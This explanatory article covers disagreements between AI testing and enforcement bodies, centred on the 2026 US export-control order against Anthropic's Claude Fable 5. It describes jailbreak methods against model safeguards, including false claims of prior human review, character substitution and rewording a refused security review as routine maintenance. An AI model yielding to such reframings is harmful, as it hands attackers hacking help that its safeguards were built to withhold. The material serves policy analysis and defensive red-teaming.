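# When government testers and enforcers disagree about a frontier AI model

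## Testing bodies, enforcement bodies and how they come to disagree

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Since 2023 several governments have set up testing bodies, public offices that measure what such models can do and how well their safeguards hold, often before public release. Most testing bodies have no power to stop a release. Where that power exists, it usually belongs to an enforcement body, which can restrict a product, withdraw it or penalise its maker. A tester and an enforcer can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline three days after a release that government testers had helped prepare.

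### What a test measures and what an enforcement decision settles

A pre-deployment test evaluates a model before its public release. Evaluators test the model's capabilities and its safeguards, and the two tests require opposite set-ups.

To measure capability, evaluators want to see what a model could do if it refused nothing. Developers frequently give them versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The evaluators then give the model problems in a dangerous field and score its answers. They can use a benchmark, which is a standard set of problems with a scoring rule. One example is DualChem, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which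 should help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. Another method measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model's help than without it. Uplift is closer to what officials worry about, but it is harder to measure because a full study needs human subjects as well as a model. The American testing body was still asking for public comment on a draft about it in late November 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

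Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Evaluators test them by attacking the model with the safeguards switched on. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it is called universal if it works across a wide range of harmful tasks or narrow if it works only on specific ones. Evaluators report the results as success rates or hours of effort. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran automated attacks that lasted 400 turns and could "rewind" the conversation whenever the model blocked them. The attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, SC World reported. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. On more realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak.

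Testing safeguards also helps developers fix them. Anthropic gave the American and British testing bodies several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that spot and block jailbreaks, and government red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points) found vulnerabilities both before and after release. Some of the attacks were very simple. An attacker could get past the safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and Anthropic patched both vulnerabilities.

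Models with the same capabilities can have very different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. A capability test with the safeguards off would score the two about the same, but that would not mean they should be released in the same way.

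In an enforcement decision, an official chooses whether to allow the product, restrict who may use it, withdraw it or penalise the maker. The official needs a legal ground, and somebody has to judge who would misuse the model and how badly, whether the same help is available elsewhere, and what the people who rely on the model would lose if it were withdrawn. Evaluators don't measure these things. An attack success rate of 5.4% is relevant to all of them but isn't enough to settle any.

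### Who can test and who can compel

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It can test AI models but cannot compel companies to do anything. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

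The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, has a testing role in cyber capability. The executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed a group of agencies to build a classified benchmark of that capability and gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the NSA can designate a model as covered but has no power under the order to hold back its release.

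The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which like CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, can impose binding requirements on companies but does not specialise in evaluating models. It administers US export controls and can require a licence before a technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals. It can impose that requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which notifies the company that it now needs an export licence for a named item.

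Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but has no power to restrict them. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, combines testing and enforcement. It can evaluate general-purpose models, and the Commission can take enforcement action against their providers.

### The CAISI agreements

CAISI gets access to models with their developers' consent. It announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating US developers to five.

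Under the agreements, CAISI evaluates models before release, assesses them again afterwards and does joint research with the developers. By that May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters when the test questions themselves would be useful to an attacker.

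NIST listed the agreements' purposes as information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do. It announced no pass mark or approval procedure, so a developer that releases a model after a good result has a clearance only in a loose sense. (A clearance here is a favourable test result, an approval or a decision not to object that a developer relies on when it releases a product.) The developer may feel that the government has had its chance to object, while an agency that signed nothing may feel that it has promised nothing. Both views are possible because the agreements are voluntary and because CAISI, as SecureWorld pointed out, still lacks permanent legal standing.

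The companies have their own reasons to take part. SecureWorld noted that cooperating lets them help define what "safe AI" means for national security, and that the testing also stimulates demand for security products. The results still have value, but CAISI depends on the goodwill of the firms it examines, because a firm that dislikes the process can refuse to submit its next model.

### Forms of disagreement

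The June 2026 pattern, in which an enforcer restricts a model that testers think well of, gets the attention because customers notice when a product disappears.

A tester may also warn of a danger and find that nobody acts, either through neglect or because no enforcer has a power that fits the danger. Export law, for example, can address foreign access to a model, but it is poorly suited to a model that would help a domestic user make a poison. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to count such cases, because they cannot tell an unpublished warning from a test that found no problem. In June 2026 the administration reportedly directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*), and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing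 its research.

When two testers disagree, finding a jailbreak or a capability counts for more than failing to find it. If CAISI finds a jailbreak and AISI does not, the jailbreak exists, and AISI's failure only gives some idea of how hard it was to find. Likewise, if one team gets a model to break into a network and another team cannot, the model has that capability. An enforcer who settles on a midpoint between an alarming result and a reassuring one is therefore making a mistake, unless there is reason to think the alarming result was a scoring error (for example, the model's exploit did not actually run, or its recipe was nonsense).

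An enforcer can also act without a test. According to Cyber Security News, one of the export rules that BIS administers lets it require a licence when it sees too great a risk that a technology will be used for a foreign military's intelligence work. Intelligence reports can help BIS judge who will get the technology and what they will do with it, which a chemistry benchmark can't show. Waiting a month for an evaluation would also be foolish if thieves had just copied a model's files.

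Giving one official both jobs hides the disagreement. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise outside the process to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as third-party assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision, which would take longer but make disagreement possible.

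### Two illustrations

A tester and an enforcer can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. The two worked examples that follow use made-up figures and do not describe any actual model.

Agencies can accept the same estimates and still disagree about withdrawing a model because they value a disaster differently. Suppose everyone in government agrees that withdrawal would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.5 percentage points and cost $3 billion, mostly in lost use. A trade agency values the disaster at $200 billion, so it expects withdrawal to save $1 billion ($200 billion multiplied by 0.005) and leaves the model available. A security agency gives more weight to deaths and the political aftermath, and values the same disaster at $1,000 billion. It expects withdrawal to save $5 billion, so it withdraws the model. Withdrawal breaks even at a valuation of $600 billion ($3 billion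 divided by 0.005).

The same sum can be run backwards to find out when better testing would help. The trade agency would withdraw the model only if doing so cut the chance of disaster by more than 1.5 percentage points. For the security agency the threshold is 0.3 points. If a new round of tests brought the estimate down to 0.2 points, both would leave the model up, and at 2 points both would withdraw it. Anywhere between 0.3 and 1.5 they will go on disagreeing however precise the tests become, because they are arguing about how bad the disaster would be and whose losses count. Evaluators have no special authority on that. (An agency whose statute tells it to consider national security alone may leave the $3 billion out of the sum, in which case any reduction in risk at all is enough.)

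**Illustration 2 (limited testing).** Testers attack a model for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the chance of finding nothing is e^(−1,000*r*). This chance is 5% when *r* is about 0.003, or one discovery every 333 hours. At any higher rate, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one jailbreak, so they can rule out higher rates at 95% confidence, but they cannot rule out one discovery every 333 hours.

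Suppose the true rate of discovering a universal jailbreak is 0.00003 an hour, a hundred times lower than that ceiling. A 1,000-hour test would come up clean about 97% of the time. But 100,000 hours of public use would produce three discoveries on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. A thousand people working around the clock would reach 100,000 hours in a little over four days. Both the tester who reported a clean result and the enforcer who expected a universal jailbreak before long would be right.

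More testing lowers the ceiling slowly, since doubling the clean hours only halves it. To be 95% confident that the chance of a discovery in those 100,000 public hours is below 5%, testers would need about 5.8 million clean hours, or some 2,900 working years.

The 1,000 hours in the example are close to a real figure. Anthropic's public bug bounty on Fable 5, which paid outsiders for the flaws they found, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak and two task-specific ones, SC World reported. If that rate held, 100,000 hours would produce around 200 task-specific jailbreaks, counting repeats, though a count of two is small enough to fit anything from about 25 to 700. Somebody was therefore nearly certain to find a task-specific jailbreak after release, and finding one would not by itself contradict the test. Anthropic's *Statement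 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the wider campaign, which included the US government, AISI and private firms, ran to thousands of hours and also found no universal jailbreak. That lowers the upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks by a modest multiple.

All of this assumes that attackers succeed at a constant rate, but in practice the rate changes. It rises as attackers build on each other's partly successful tricks and automate the search with better models. Some attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, also have more skill and patience than most bounty hunters. Other things push the rate down. Testers find the easy tricks first and the developer closes them before release, monitoring catches some attackers partway through, and one hour from a government tester with inside access may be worth many from an outsider. Most hours of public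 use are also not attacks, so the calculation should count only the hours people spend trying to break the safeguards. The 95% figure gives a sense of how much larger the public is than any test team, but it would be worthless as a forecast for a particular model.

### Other sources of disagreement

Testers and enforcers sometimes answer different questions. CAISI can report that a model's safeguards are strong while another official doubts that the company would respond well if they failed. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official gave Anthropic's conduct as the reason for the June controls. No safeguard test score could have confirmed or refuted that complaint. Outsiders also cannot always check which question the government wants answered. CBS News' *White House framework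 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10.

Evaluators and enforcers may hold different evidence even when they are asking the same question. An enforcer may have a tip or an intercepted message that it will not show to evaluators, and evaluators may have signed confidentiality terms about what they saw. Even officials who look at the same jailbreak have no common scale for rating it, whereas software security rates the severity of flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic wrote after the June dispute that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed to score each one on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily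 someone could find it. Anthropic's product had just been offline, so it has an obvious interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, but the gap it describes is real. Without a shared scale, officials can disagree about whether a jailbreak produces routine bug-fixing or a cyberweapon.

Testers and enforcers can also disagree because they assess a model at different times. A test covers one version of the model, with one set of filters, against the attacks known at the time. After release, developers retrain the filters, users connect the model to new tools, and attackers publish new methods. An enforcer who acts three months later may in effect be assessing a different product, with better or worse protection than the one that passed.

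Testers and enforcers can also disagree because they have access to different versions of the model. An evaluator who works with the safeguards removed sees the full capability but learns nothing about how well the public version resists misuse. An enforcement official who has only tried the public version may see little besides refusals. They can reconcile these findings by comparing notes carefully, but if each reads only the other's conclusion, "very dangerous" and "very safe" look like a contradiction.

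Finally, political control can create a disagreement or hide one. CAISI's position has been weak throughout 2026. SecureWorld reported that White House officials had its new director, Collin Burns, removed in April, four days into the job, over his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In the same article, a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics of closer White House control fear that officials could alter or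 mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry, the Associated Press reported in the story that ABC News carried, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but if testers and enforcers answer to the same few people, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached a view independently.

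## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

The dispute over Fable 5 was about its filters. Anthropic and the US government agreed that the model behind them could do serious damage in the wrong hands, and the test results bear them out. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its pre-release tests, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off wrote a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of trials. Opus 4.8, until then the strongest model that Anthropic offered to the general public, managed 8.8%. (Both attacked a copy of the engine without the browser's outer defences, so neither figure is a rate for breaking into a real browser.)

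Anthropic designed the filters to keep that difference from ordinary users. A probe reads Fable 5's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If the request is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. If the filters work, Fable 5 should be about as useful to a hacker as Opus 4.8. The harm in a jailbreak depends on how far it moves an attacker from 8.8% towards 88.4%. For most of June the two sides were in effect arguing about whether any attacker had moved above 8.8%.

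### Testing and notice before the release

Anthropic gave AISI the final launch version of the cyber safeguards and brought in several private testing firms. It expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It planned to make them slow and costly enough that it would catch attackers before they could work at scale, and it began keeping customer traffic for 30 days to help catch them.

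Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times in advance and that the government did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic goes further and says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable. Explicit approval is much safer to rely on than silence, but neither article names an official who gave it.

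It also isn't obvious which office could have given it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explained that the executive order of June 2 had divided model testing among the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others, and had not given CAISI the central role. Several people told Lawrence that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. So each side thought it had an understanding with the other, but those understandings seem to have differed.

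### Three days on sale

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that the models could be jailbroken. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and a major investor in it, so officials could not easily dismiss its warning as an attempt to hurt a rival. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

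Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down over a "national security threat", with no further details. Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people involved, describes the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. The deadline passed at 2:30 with both models still online.

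The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It used the department's export-control powers to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everybody, including American customers, whom the order did not require it to cut off. By about 10 p.m., users had lost Fable 5. A US official confirmed the next day that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Nolan reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

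### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and the two sides held virtual meetings every day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government was worried about who could use the model, because restricting access to a short list of known American users is also a safeguard.

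The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter aimed at the behaviour Amazon had reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. His department's testing centre, however, had no approval procedure.

### What Amazon's researchers showed

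Amazon's report is not public. Outsiders know its contents mainly through Anthropic, the company under restriction, and Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security. Moussouris is well qualified and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, but she read the report at Anthropic's request.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes how the researchers ran the test. They took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models for a security review. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then reworded the request as ordinary maintenance, and the model complied. They took several more steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case the model had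 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its June 12 statement.

Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for ways in. Amazon had therefore shown that a user could get Fable 5 to do something its filters would normally refuse, and Anthropic does not dispute this.

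Anthropic responded by giving the same material to other models to see what an attacker would gain from the technique. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

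This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, because if Haiku 4.5 can produce them, withdrawing Fable 5 doesn't keep them from anybody. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's test material seems to have been easy, and a test that every model passes can't show which model is most capable. The rewording might have let through only routine repair work, or it might have let through a good deal more that these samples didn't require.

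A better experiment would apply the technique to hard targets, where the two underlying models differ. For example, if Fable 5 still scored near 8.8% on the Firefox test with the rewording, that would show Anthropic was right, while a score near 88% would show the Commerce Department was. Anthropic and CAISI may well have run a test like this during the eighteen days, but Anthropic's public account doesn't include such a result.

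Officials described a more serious problem than Moussouris did. Lawrence reported their claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. If the claim is true, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not address the main finding. But the six companies have published nothing to support it, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that outside research since the release had found no way around the safeguards on hacking.

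Anthropic's own rules only partly support its description of the episode as routine defensive work. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's filters should stop. The list classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. It classes developing exploits as high-risk and meant to be blocked, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one exploit in Amazon's report was probably harmless, because Haiku 4.5 could write it too, but it was still the kind of output Anthropic had built the filters to prevent.

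### AISI's progress and the private testers

AISI had a more worrying result before the release than the one Moussouris describes. Its red-teamers used manual and automated attacks and probing by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In about two more days they extended it to tasks in which the model acts over many turns, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and they were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 went on sale.

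Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, posted on the day of the release that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Wheatley (2026) quotes the post in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* and says it is unclear whether AISI's work influenced the American order. Anthropic had disclosed the progress in its launch announcement and included AISI's interim findings in the system card, so officials in Washington could have learned that skilled attackers were making progress without hearing it from Amazon.

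AISI's results were interim and came from a compressed test, during which the team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of long task. AISI therefore asked readers not to use the hours it had spent to compare the strength of Fable 5's safeguards with another model's. The results would not support a critic who said that Fable 5 "fell in hours", or Anthropic if it cited the unfinished attack as proof of strength.

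AISI had separately tested the capabilities behind Fable 5's filters by giving early versions of Mythos 5 a simulated company network to attack. The model took over the network completely in 6 of 10 attempts, matching the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 failed on a simulated industrial control system that Mythos Preview had beaten in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulations had no active defenders. AISI judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside. A full jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the public roughly the same capabilities.

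Most of the private testers had less success than AISI. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours using established techniques to try to get ransomware from the model, and failed. ALICE found inconsistent blocking of marginal requests but could not get any of the assigned tasks completed. Trajectory Labs did better. It built a custom attack that exploited a Firefox flaw and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version of the filters. It also spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method developed by AISI, but found no universal jailbreak.

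Many of these tests ran on Opus 4.8 with very similar filters, not on Fable 5 itself. These included most of the private firms' work and the public bug bounty, with its 100,000 attempts. Unlike real attackers, the bounty hunters also had no programming access to the model and could not rewind a conversation after a block, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

The most favourable result came from an external partner that Anthropic does not name. It sent Fable 5 single harmful questions about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. AISI got answers to similar questions within hours. The most likely explanation is that AISI developed a new jailbreak, while the partner tried only existing ones. Officials comparing the two results should have relied on AISI's to judge whether a determined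 team could bypass the safeguards, and on the partner's to judge whether a low-effort attacker could do so with a copied prompt.

### What the NSA and CAISI concluded

The NSA is the only American agency reported to have checked Amazon's finding before the order. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the NSA to audit the finding, and the agency concluded that the guardrails could be stripped away. This account is secondhand, and the NSA appears to have published nothing. eWeek doesn't report whether the agency reproduced Amazon's technique or devised another, how long that took, or what the model did once the guardrails were gone. The NSA's conclusion might describe anything from a reworded repair request to the full use of Mythos 5. A reworded request would add little to Amazon's report, but full use of Mythos 5 would justify most of what the Commerce Department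 did.

CAISI's view has reached the public only through Anthropic. In its June 30 post, the company wrote that CAISI researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine repeated the judgement and attributed it to Anthropic. CAISI seems to have issued no statement of its own, which is consistent with the administration reportedly telling it that month to stop publishing its reports on leading models.

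Anthropic had a reason to paraphrase the finding flatteringly. But it had just spent eighteen days trying to regain the trust of the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, and inventing a Commerce finding on the day of its release would have been a very foolish risk. The gist is probably accurate, though "extraordinarily" may be Anthropic's word.

CAISI's view before June 9 is harder to establish. Anthropic said on June 12 that the US government had taken part in weeks of red-teaming before the launch, but it did not name the agency or report a separate American result. The cyber chapter of the system card names AISI and several private firms, but not CAISI. Anthropic also did not date CAISI's test of the old filters, which could have taken place after the order. The evidence does not establish that CAISI was the unnamed partner, or that it had passed Fable 5 before the Commerce Department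 restricted it.

CAISI and the NSA may not have disagreed about any fact. If CAISI was comparing Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models and the NSA was asking whether anyone could get past them, they could both be right, since even the strongest safeguards available can fail against a skilled enough attacker. But an official with 90 minutes to spare would hear "extraordinarily strong" as a reason to leave the model up and "can be stripped away" as a reason to take it down, though neither description establishes how much an attacker would gain.

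### The argument over who refused what

The administration based its case on Anthropic's conduct as well as on the jailbreak. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote in a post the day after the order that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a way past the model's guardrails. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

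Unnamed officials were angrier. One complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had distributed the model anyway. That was true, and Anthropic had said so publicly on launch day, but every other developer with a model on the market has done the same knowing the same risk, so this doesn't set Anthropic apart. A source familiar with the government's thinking made the better argument that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access when it heard about it, "rather than dismissing as isolated".

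A source close to Anthropic told Lawrence that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details, only the request to pull the model within 90 minutes. The two sides also dispute whether Amodei was hard to reach that day. According to Nolan's summary of Politico's account, Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

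These accounts are easier to reconcile than either side's tone suggests. Amodei disputed the severity and left the model up, which officials took as a refusal. The choice between fixing and withdrawing the model came with a 90-minute deadline, and the new filter took until the end of the month, so withdrawal was the only practical option that Friday afternoon.

The government still had a reasonable case for a pause. Pausing voluntarily over the weekend would have embarrassed Anthropic and lost it some revenue, but the company could have ended the pause once its engineers had read the report. If the alarming version of the finding had turned out to be right, the harm from leaving the model up would have been much harder to undo. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak, though it could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic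 said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. If officials did have such evidence, their haste makes more sense, but they also had strong reason to tell Anthropic, which could have searched its traffic for the group.

Anthropic's broader objection was that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people have. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such holes and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who told CyberScoop that some restrictions on exporting frontier models may be warranted, made a similar complaint about the lack of clear rules.

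Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because it was the same find, repair and test routine that defenders run every day, and that any attempt to remove it would make the model less useful for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that models like Mythos were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws. According to Kahn, a source suggested to Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had made the dispute worse, because the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on what the report contained, and if the government doubted her reading, it could have sent the report to someone it trusted more.

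She turned out to be partly wrong, because Anthropic did build a filter that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. But it admitted that the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as she had predicted. Other experts feared more broadly that developers would strip useful abilities out of their models to stay out of trouble, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The later record is mildly reassuring. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker hacking skills than Mythos 5, it kept Fable 5's safeguards except that it permitted some work on vulnerabilities in source code.

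### Whether safeguards can be impossible to bypass

While the models were offline, Axios described two ways they might be restored, in a report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Anthropic could ensure that nobody could jailbreak its models, which Axios said may be impossible. Otherwise, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said, the solution might be an "attitude fix", after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy".

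No test could show that a developer had met the demand for jailbreak-proof models, because a clean result only limits how often attacks succeed. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that AISI had broken the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, although the effort required had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. Nobody forced GPT-5.5 off the market, although AISI found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April 2026, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS.

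The administration's answer to that comparison, which an official gave to Axios, was that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is a reasonable principle, since a jailbreak matters more when the model behind it is more dangerous. But the decisive question is then how much of Mythos 5's capability a given jailbreak releases. Anthropic had addressed this with a comparison to weaker models, while the government had published nothing on it.

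Testing could support a more modest standard. The government might require that a skilled team with a stated level of access fail to find a universal jailbreak in, say, ten days. It might require a developer to block any reported technique within a fixed time and have CAISI check the fix. AISI or CAISI could report a pass or a fail on either requirement. Fable 5 might have failed a ten-day test, given how far AISI got in about two days, but Anthropic would at least have known before June 9 what it had to pass.

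The government eventually lifted the controls after something closer to a check that the specific flaw had been fixed. Anthropic's new filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the filter. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises look like a change in the company's attitude.

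Blocking over 99% of attempts is a good result against one technique, but an attacker can keep trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says that what leaks in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring should detect somebody sending the same blocked request a hundred times. The figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how often other techniques would succeed.

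### The scale for jailbreak severity

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on the four criteria Anthropic proposed on June 30, named in the draft as capability gain (over the tools already available), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, however, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other criteria.

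The published evidence puts the Amazon finding there, because weaker models reproduced every result in it. The table rates Amazon's technique and AISI's unfinished jailbreak on these axes. The ratings are rough, unofficial readings of the public accounts.

| Axis | Amazon's technique | AISI's interim jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on the reported samples; untested in public on harder targets | Unknown, because AISI did not publish what the model produced |
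| Breadth | Several flaws, but one kind of task | Several kinds of offensive question, and parts of longer tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Simple request, followed by several steps by hand | Low at the time, since long tasks did not finish reliably |
| Discoverability | High, since the press described it within days | Low, if AISI has kept the method private |

AISI's jailbreak looks more serious than Amazon's technique on breadth, and possibly on capability gain. Yet Amazon's technique, by most accounts, led to the order, while AISI's jailbreak led to a paragraph in a system card. If the Commerce Department had used this scale on June 12, it would have had to ask what Amazon's technique added before acting on it, and might have paid more attention to AISI.

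One weakness of the scale is that whoever scores capability gain can override all the other axes with a zero, and that scorer will most likely be the developer. Giving Amazon's technique a zero assumes that the samples fairly represent what the rewording could unlock. An assessor who suspected that the rewording would also work on harder code could reasonably give the technique a one or a two, and its high discoverability would then count against it.

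Measuring a jailbreak against available tools also means that the baseline changes as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is right for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal would achieve nothing when other tools can do the same thing. It works less well for judging risk across the industry, because as every developer's models get better at hacking, each jailbreak looks less important even though attackers are getting stronger.

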